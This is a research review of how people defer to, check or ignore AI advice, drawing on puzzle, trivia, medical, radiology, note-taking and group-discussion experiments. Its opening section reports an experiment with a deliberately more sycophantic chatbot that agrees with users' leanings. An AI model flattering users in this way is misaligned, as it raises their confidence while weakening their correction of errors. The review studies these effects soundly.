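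Conlon and Schwardmann found that the default chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% expected the two groups to end up further apart, as would happen if agreement pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Without a chat, the groups' final choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The default chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth, while the more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than others did, so familiarity did not seem to make them more suggestible.

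There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so moving away from a first leaning is not always an improvement. But on tasks with a correct answer, the default chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This small gain supports the claim that a second opinion can help people catch mistakes even when the AI knows what they think and mostly argues for it.

A leaning someone formed a minute ago is also easier to shift than a decision a panel has argued over for a day. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement might do more harm when people's identity or self-image is at stake, as it often is in politics and personal conflicts. The participants' certainty also gives some reason for caution. It rose after both kinds of chat, but it rose more with the more sycophantic chatbot. That chatbot also reduced errors less, although the difference was not always significant.

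These results are easier to reconcile with the number puzzle if we compare what each AI showed people. The confirming chatbot in the puzzle showed only numbers that fitted the guess, and the default one had much the same effect. In the decision tasks, more than a third of the considerations went against the person's view. Conlon and Schwardmann found that this mix of arguments was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the chatbot's flattery or overall agreement. Under the formula above, a warm reply with one serious objection counts as a yes, and a panel that only wanted to know whether it could send the letters would treat it the same way. But if the reply praises all five choices and mentions that one applicant has budgeted for only half of her staff, the panel can check her file.

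## Whether people defer more than the AI's accuracy warrants

A second opinion from an AI helps only if people give it the right weight, which depends on how accurate they are without the AI and how well they can recognise its mistakes.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

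In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could open a chat window with an AI assistant beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with the assistant opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. They then followed 92.7% of the assistant's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

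People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points higher than people who worked alone. Their average accuracy was only about 5 points higher, because about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

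The second experiment added time pressure. All 485 participants had the assistant on every puzzle but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When working alone, 46.9% of people solved the puzzle with no time limit and 32.6% solved it with one. The limit hardly changed how often people followed the assistant's wrong answers (74.6% without it, 72.3% with it), but those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one in time. Among people with the time limit, those who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it at most once solved 34.0%.

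In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% among people without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they tried alone. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their results do not show which of them helped.

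### How accurate the AI needs to be

These results also show how good an AI must be before access to it helps. Suppose it is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, and people behave as they did in the first experiment. Their expected accuracy in per cent is then:

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*)

Average accuracy with the AI equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone when *a*, the share of puzzles the AI gets right, is (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 0.36. Access to the AI therefore raises average accuracy if the AI is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. If people had followed right and wrong answers equally often, the threshold would have been their own accuracy, about 46%. It is lower because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

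| Condition | Solved alone | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even | Expected score with an AI that is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% | 69% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% | 67% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% | 79% |

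This supports the division-of-labour view. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people who followed most of its advice would score about 69%, 23 points more than they would alone. At a confidence of 77, they would also be only 8 points too confident, whereas people who worked alone were almost 20 points too confident. Pay and feedback raise the accuracy the AI needs to break even, because people who try harder solve more puzzles themselves.

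However, 69% is still 26 points below the AI's own score, and the first experiment suggests this is mostly because people didn't consult the AI. When the assistant was right, people still failed to solve 29% of the puzzles. Rejecting its answer can account for about 4 of those 29 points, since people opened the window on 54.4% of the puzzles it got right and rejected 7.3% of the answers they saw. The other 25 points must come from puzzles on which they never opened it. They solved about 45% of those, much the same as people who had no AI. These people therefore deferred less than the AI's high accuracy warranted.

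The estimate for a 95% accurate AI assumes that people would treat it like one that is wrong half the time. They would probably consult it more often and check it less. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists declining vigilance after repeated accurate outputs among the ways that work with AI can fail. Less checking would barely affect average accuracy. If the AI were wrong on 5 puzzles in 100, people behaving as they did in the experiment would solve 1.6 of those 5. Someone who copied every answer would solve none of them but would still get 95 of the 100 right.

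A loss of vigilance matters more when a rare error does far more harm than an ordinary one. An average score doesn't capture this difference because it counts all errors equally. A grant panel, for example, loses little by funding the sixth-best project instead of the fifth, but a lot by funding an applicant who invented her partners.

### What a high follow rate shows about checking

Across the three experiments, people followed the AI in 73.2% of the trials in which they consulted it and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave count every trial in which people followed a wrong answer as cognitive surrender. In another 19.7% of the trials, people rejected the AI's answer and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but got the puzzle wrong. These figures don't measure how much checking people did.

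The follow rate also overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. In the first experiment, accuracy was 14.3 points lower with a wrong AI than with no AI. If all of that loss occurred on the 52.8% of puzzles where people opened the window, the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of those puzzles, far below the follow rate of 79.8%. This effect is still large, because people would have solved about 46% of the puzzles alone, so the wrong advice made them miss more than half of the puzzles they would have got right. This estimate assumes that people who opened the window were as good at the puzzles as everyone else.

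Someone can also check an answer and miss the mistake. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, as we would expect if some of the others checked but couldn't find the error. But people who enjoy effortful thinking were also more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle, which suggests that willingness to make the effort mattered too. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers.

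Small payments and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, which is the best evidence that they had not been checking as carefully as they could. But feedback also showed people that the assistant made mistakes, so more careful checking may not explain the whole increase. Shaw and Nave treat the deference that remained as a sign of surrender, but participants had little chance to learn how unreliable the assistant was. If they opened its window on about half of the six puzzles that offered it, a typical participant saw three of its answers, one or two of them wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to be good at arithmetic could reasonably need more evidence than that before trusting it less.

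Researchers could learn more about whether deference is excessive by recording what people do between reading an answer and accepting it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment on wrong AI answers that measured whether people relied on the answers, asked follow-up questions about the AI's confidence, and tried to verify the answers. This would distinguish people who checked an answer but missed the error from people who never checked, although the measures would not detect a calculation redone mentally.

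### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, where participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all of them wrongly.

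In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third and fourth experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows results from the fourth experiment, in which these terms appeared on screen with every question. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

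| Condition | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points when the AI was available. About 30 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have declined, and about 17 from questions they would have got right. Some people therefore gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge. With money at stake, people consulted it less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and rejected more of its answers. On these figures, they would still have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

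In the third experiment, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when the AI was available and no money was at stake. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, and people declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This does not quite follow, because whether reliance is sensible depends on what people can know about the source, and these participants had no feedback from which to learn that the AI was failing. Several stronger models the team tried got most of the questions right, though all of them failed on the hardest, so a participant who assumed that an AI would know the colour of a film costume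 was making a reasonable guess about AI systems in general. The team did not record whether people checked the advice elsewhere, and they acknowledge that an AI that is usually right might have a different effect on people's willingness to decline.

The result is more worrying as evidence about how well people recognize their own ignorance. People can tell that a question is hard partly by noticing that they have nothing to say, and an AI that always produces an answer stops them from noticing. If a grant panel asks whether a project is likely to succeed, the best answer may be that nobody can tell from the file, and the panel is less likely to reach that answer when an AI offers a verdict.

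### Doctors with flawed advice

Doctors can check an AI's advice against their professional knowledge, but its errors still mislead them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups used ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

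Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free ones. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

Because every doctor had access to AI, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Doctors given flawed advice also resisted many of the errors and still put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. If each inserted error pointed to a wrong diagnosis, a doctor who copied every recommendation would have been right in only half of the cases.

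The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that compared AI advice with a baseline. Correct AI support greatly improved their chance of making the right decision, and incorrect support lowered their accuracy below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. Deferring in those cases can be a sensible use of limited time, but it means that the errors that are hardest to find get the least scrutiny.

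*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on what happens after people have come to place some trust in an AI. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
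|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. The experiment gives limited support to the idea that people stop noticing an AI's occasional mistakes, because 12 errors in 40 is far from rare. It also doesn't show how much the AI's reliable start contributed, since every radiologist had one. The middle column shows that radiologists at every level still rated about a fifth of the mammograms wrongly when the right rating was on the screen, so the same people who accepted bad advice also rejected good advice.

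### Experts who ignore good advice

People who rely too little on an accurate AI can lose much of its benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources alone had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained only about 2 of those 16 points.

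Some of the doctors may have overruled GPT-4's diagnosis, but others may have looked up a detail and never asked for a diagnosis, like the people in Shaw and Nave's experiment who left the chat window closed. So the result doesn't prove that the doctors read good advice and rejected it. In a real clinic, a doctor may also notice something about a patient that the AI doesn't know, but that can't explain this result, because GPT-4 worked from the same written cases as the doctors.

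The result does not hold for every way of working with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors receive training or follow a collaborative procedure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, citing Agarwal and colleagues (2023), claims that people also discount AI when it is right. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has seen doctors do this. "You can err in both directions," he said in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*.

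Studies usually find that people discount advice from other people too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, when meeting halfway would have made them more accurate. Participants in their own experiments deferred heavily, perhaps because few of them had a firm answer to defend, as a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis does. If that is the reason, the same grant panel might defer too much on an unfamiliar budget question and too little on the quality of research in its own field.

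### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

If people deferred exactly when they should, a person with an AI would do at least as well as whichever of them is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

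The result depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One study in the analysis shows this clearly because it used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
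|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people gained 14 points from the AI but would have gained 18 by copying its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the bird results, where people kept most of their own right answers and took the AI's when it was right and they were wrong.

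The 2024 analysis mostly covers classification systems that predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated it in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), considering only generative AI and using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but their results resemble the earlier ones, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the pattern.

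When people working with a more accurate AI score lower than the AI alone, they have overruled it too often or in the wrong cases. This is not evidence that they deferred too much on average, since always deferring would have matched the AI's score. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, which concludes that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. Acting on that conclusion requires knowing which is better, and a doctor facing a new kind of case may not know.

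Combining people with AI may not help even when the people are experts. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied attempts to reproduce published research, a task for which they still consider expert judgment indispensable. AI help gave the human teams no measurable advantage, and teams that had it detected fewer major errors than teams that did not.

Part of the problem may be that most experiments give people no way to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, people and AI together tended to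 do better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), although neither figure differed clearly from zero.

The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). People may need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations to believe. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. The figure for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 of the 370 results.

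Berger and colleagues cite a more basic objection from Jessica Hullman and others, that some experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal reasoner to identify the right answer. This applies to the film questions, where participants who could not remember a scene had only the AI's answer to go on. It applies less to Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic. Because those participants could have caught the assistant's mistakes, their failures to do so are better evidence of a lack of scrutiny than the higher error rates in the film study.

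People and AI can also do better together when nobody has to decide whom to follow. Berger and colleagues note well-documented gains over both the person and the AI when a formula combines their independent judgments. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation and the tasks differed in other ways. A grant panel, for example, could have the AI check the arithmetic in forty budgets while the members judge the research, so that they decide whom to trust for each type of work rather than for each answer.

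## Whether people think less while the AI is helping

Having an AI check the arithmetic in forty budgets saves a panel's members some work, but they don't necessarily think less. Their total effort may fall, or it may move to framing requests, checking answers or reading the research plans. Both can happen at once. If a member saves three hours of reading and spends one of them checking summaries, some of her effort has moved, but the total has still fallen.

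Effort that shifts from one task to another may also help the decision less. She could learn a lot about the applicants by spending an hour comparing the summaries with their files, but she learns little if she spends it rewording a request.

### From doing to overseeing

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which sells such tools, and Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants gave 936 usable examples of real tasks they had done with AI. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and why, and rated how much effort six kinds of thinking had taken compared with doing the task without AI.

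Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. The table shows their effort ratings, leaving out examples where they considered an activity irrelevant.

| Activity | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling or finding information | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
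| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues conclude from people's written comments that critical thinking shifts from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for laws relevant to a case had to check its answers by hand because it tended to make things up to support his points. Another participant found that fitting AI-generated code into existing code took more effort than writing the code themselves.

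The ratings are better evidence that people put in less effort overall than that they shifted effort from producing work to checking it. A simple shift should have made evaluation harder, but people reported less effort on evaluation more than three times as often as they reported more. Reports of more effort were still about three times as common for evaluation as for any other activity, so checking probably makes up a larger share of a smaller total.

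The ratings could miss some of the new work, however, because the six activities don't include putting a need into words that an AI can act on. Forty-five participants mentioned this as extra effort.

People varied widely in how carefully they checked AI summaries. One person checked that a summary had taken all the information into account, while another, who had an AI summarise meeting minutes, thought the task too trivial for critical thinking. Time pressure mattered too. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time to think about the results.

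People also don't automatically put the effort they save to better use. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved office workers time but did not detectably change the mix of tasks they did. It also cites a two-year study in which programmers with AI code completion moved towards coding and away from project management. If a panel member made a similar shift, spending less time conferring with colleagues and more time on her own files, the decision might not improve.

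### Why the surveys cannot establish a cause

Lee and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in the AI's ability to do each task and in their own. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, that would mean a chance of about 43%, while an extra point of confidence in their own ability would mean about 66%. General trust in AI did not predict whether people reported critical thinking once the analysis included these ratings, so confidence about the particular task seems to matter more.

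Confidence in the AI may make people think less critically, but the same pattern could arise in other ways. Suppose a panel member asks for a summary of a simple two-page budget. The task is easy, so she is confident in the AI and reports no critical thinking, but her confidence didn't cause the lack of thinking. Another member may trust the AI's summaries because she checked the first twenty and found them sound, in which case her earlier thinking produced her confidence.

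The participants' answers are also uncertain because they compared their effort with a version of the task they had to remember or imagine. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort in general with less effort on critical thinking, especially when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. To test whether trusting the AI causes people to think less, researchers could randomly give some people reason to trust it more, then record what each group checked.

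A survey of students has similar limits, although its statistical model is more elaborate. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports on 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in AI, their routine use of it and three habits in their coursework: reflecting on what they understood, wanting to know why things work, and thinking critically.

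The team used structural equation modelling to estimate several connected associations at once, from trust to use and from use to each habit. Students who trusted AI more used it more, with a coefficient of 0.64. The coefficients from use to the habits were −0.66 for reflection, −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for wanting to understand. The reflection coefficient means that a student one standard deviation higher in AI use scored about two thirds of a standard deviation lower in reflection, with the model's other factors held constant.

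These results support the claim that heavy users report less engagement with their coursework, and that trust is linked to lower engagement mainly through heavier use. They do not show which came first. The researchers used theory to decide which factor influences which in their model, and a model with those directions reversed could fit the same answers. For example, a student who never liked reflecting on her coursework might use AI more for that reason. Choudhuri and colleagues accept that they found associations, although they often write that use "affects" engagement.

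They also propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate work become less able to do it and so delegate more. A single survey cannot detect such a cycle. The associations were also no stronger among students with more AI experience, so there is no sign that the debt builds up over time, though these students may differ in other ways.

The two surveys measured different kinds of confidence, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Office workers who were confident in their own ability to do a task reported more critical thinking, while students who were confident with computers used AI more and reported less engagement. A panel member who knows how to judge a research plan has something to compare the AI's answer with, which someone who is only good with software may lack.

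### Recordings from essay writers

Brain recordings don't rely on people to rate their own thinking. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different electrodes is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them.

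Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had written without help switched to ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed some of the earlier differences. Kosmyna and colleagues call this an accumulation of cognitive debt.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the sample was too small to support such conclusions. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also find it unclear how Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives if the tools made no difference.

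Counts of "significant connections" are also easy to misread. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Stanković and colleagues counted more of these connections in one frequency band for ChatGPT users than for people without tools. Lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy or lower motivation.

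In the final session, people wrote on topics they had already written about, and no group repeated a topic with the same tool. This makes it hard to separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of familiarity with the topic.

The quoting test is easier to interpret than the recordings, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those with no tools, so using an outside tool did not alone impair recall. People may simply find it harder to repeat sentences they did not compose. Stanković and colleagues also point out that someone can understand an argument without remembering its wording, and that the study did not report what participants said about their arguments.

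The critics think the results reflect differences in attention more than in learning. A difference in attention would still matter, because a panel member who attends less to an application while an AI summarises it is thinking about it less. But the experiment is too small, and its statistics are reported too unclearly, to show how large any difference is.

Evidence from a much larger group also suggests that people think less when AI is helping. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them. But a student who copies an answer has handed over the whole problem, so this is better evidence about full delegation than about secretarial help.

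### What a summary saves people from doing

In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Xinyue Chen and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested help that is closer to what a grant panel would request. Thirty people who found note-taking difficult watched three lectures of about nine minutes each, using a different version of an AI tool for each lecture. One version gave them a live transcript, one a short summary about every 15 seconds, and one structured notes every minute or two. In all three versions, people could copy the AI's text into their own notes, edit it or ignore it.

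Immediately after each lecture, they answered questions without their notes, then revised their answers with the notes in front of them.

| | Transcript | Short summaries | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without notes | 11.9 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Average score with notes | 13.3 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Overall mental effort, from 1 to 9 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Share of copied AI points that people edited | 26% | 40% | 8% |

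People understood the lectures best with the short summaries, whether or not they could consult their notes. The difference between the transcript and the structured notes is less certain, and was not significant when people could consult their notes.

Despite the paper's title, overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the versions. People found it easier to write notes and read the AI's text with the structured notes than with the transcript. But they understood less with the structured notes than with the short summaries while reporting almost the same overall effort, so effort ratings alone would not have revealed the loss in understanding.

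People copied similar numbers of points from the short summaries and the structured notes, but they edited five times as large a share of the points from the summaries. With the summaries, they still had to select and arrange points, whereas the structured notes came with much of this already done. The transcript left them even more to do, but much of that work was deciphering spoken language while the lecture went on. Being spared that work seems to have helped people understand, but being spared the work of organising the material seems to have done harm.

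Timing could also explain part of the result. The short summaries appeared while people could still remember the passage, whereas the structured notes came up to two minutes later. The experiment also had no group without AI. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a study by Kreijkes and others that helps fill this gap. In that study, secondary school students who relied on AI-generated notes found comprehension tasks easier and put in less effort than students who made their own notes, but they remembered less.

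People were poor judges of which help served them best. The Michigan participants liked the structured notes most and rated them as more helpful to their understanding than the transcript. Kewenig and colleagues found the reverse mismatch when they had people specify their goals and divide up a writing task before the AI produced a draft. These people wrote better briefs than a comparison group but rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. A grant panel's satisfaction with its summaries is therefore weak evidence that the summaries helped its members think.

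A panel member can stop and reread an application, so she may lose less than someone at a live lecture. But a polished one-page summary, like the structured notes, leaves her little to select or arrange. She might understand an application better if the AI gave her a few sentences on each part and she wrote the overall assessment herself.

### The work of understanding an answer

An AI's answer can also create work for the person who asked for it. Wang and colleagues studied conversations about money and health and found that the signs of difficulty varied with the user's purpose. The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a sign of difficulty were twice as high in conversations with a given purpose as in those without it.

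| User's purpose | Repeated a request: money | Repeated a request: health | Asked for clarification: money | Asked for clarification: health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Compare options | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.81 | No clear difference |
| Carry out complex research | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.28 | No clear difference |
| Learn about a subject | 1.80 | No clear difference | 2.57 | 1.31 |

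Users had difficulty much more often when they wanted to learn about a subject than when they wanted to look up a fact, though both tasks leave the decision with the user. People who ask an AI to compare options or explain a subject may therefore avoid a search but have to work to understand the reply.

Simplifying the wording would not necessarily reduce this effort. In conversations about money, users asked for clarification less often as answers got longer if the answers contained relatively little information per word, but more often if they were dense. Long answers were also associated with more confusion when their words and sentences were easy to read. Such an answer may still contain more alternatives and qualifications than the user can keep track of. If a panel asks for shorter or plainer summaries, the text could be easier to read but the applications no easier to compare.

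This evidence shows that reading AI output can be demanding, but not that effort has shifted. Wang and colleagues did not compare their participants with people who did the same research without AI, which might have been harder still. Users may also repeat a request because the AI failed to do what they asked. In conversations about money, the odds of a repeated request were about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT, after adjusting for the user's purpose and features of the answers. The gap may exist because different people choose each product, but it could also mean that repeated requests partly reflect how well a product follows instructions.

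### Which claim fits which task

The evidence suggests that people put in less effort overall when AI helps them find information, condense it and draft text, even though checking its output takes some effort. The office workers' ratings fit this pattern, as does the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which people reported less effort with AI although they saved no time on average. Because that experiment included a group working without AI, it is better evidence than either survey that AI causes the drop in effort.

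The claim that people shift their effort rather than reduce it has more support when they use AI to learn about a subject, compare options or do research. They still have to understand the answer, and people who know the subject or fear the consequences of a mistake often check it too. Even in these cases, there is little evidence that people spend the effort they save on the judgments that matter most.

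Researchers cannot tell which claim is right for a grant panel from a single rating at the end of a task. They would have to randomly assign similar panels to work with the files alone, with finished summaries as well, or with short summaries of each part. They could then record how long members spent writing requests, reading the AI's text, opening files and comparing finalists. Lee and colleagues suggest asking people to think aloud, which would help distinguish careful reading from skimming. At the end, members would answer questions about the finalists that required a good understanding of the full applications.

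Suppose members need ten hours to read the files without summaries and four hours with finished ones. If their effort shifts to other work, they should spend much of the six hours saved checking doubtful claims and comparing the strongest projects. If they finish six hours earlier instead, their effort has fallen. Their answers to the questions about the finalists would then show whether they had lost any understanding or had only skipped unproductive reading.

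## What happens to discussion when an AI joins a group

Most experiments so far involve one person and one AI. Members of a grant panel, for example, can also question each other, and one may know something about an applicant that the others don't. An AI that joins their discussion could encourage or replace this exchange, depending partly on the role the panel gives it.

### From facilitator to voting member

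An AI can join a group as a facilitator, which manages the discussion without taking a side; as an assistant, which offers opinions that members can ignore; or as a full member with a vote. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge announced that an AI had joined its board, but according to later reports it was only an observer, because Hong Kong doesn't allow non-human directors.

*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI as a full member of ten groups, each with two English teachers in China. The three members separately ranked three student essays, discussed their rankings and decided by majority vote. The study is now mainly of historical interest because a person partly simulated the AI. A neural network scored the essays, but a researcher listened to the discussion, chose when the AI would speak and selected a template for each answer. The teachers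 learned this only afterwards.

Teachers mostly turned to the AI when they disagreed with its scores or with each other. In one group, two teachers disagreed about whether an essay was off-topic, so one asked the AI. Another teacher asked it to assess both their views, but no template covered that question. Teachers also asked the AI for reasons, such as why it had criticized an essay's opening sentence.

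Participants found the AI competent because it seemed objective and consistent, and because it did not give way to senior colleagues, as they themselves sometimes did. Twelve of the 20 appreciated its questions, which made them reconsider their own reasoning. But participants also found it rigid. It repeatedly quoted the same sentences, raised points unrelated to the current discussion and hardly responded to their arguments.

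Eight teachers supported giving the AI an equal vote and five strongly opposed it. Others wanted its vote to count for less, or to observe it for a long time first. Some doubted that a machine could judge content and style. One worried that people in awe of its data would already follow its opinion, so a vote would give it more power than the humans had.

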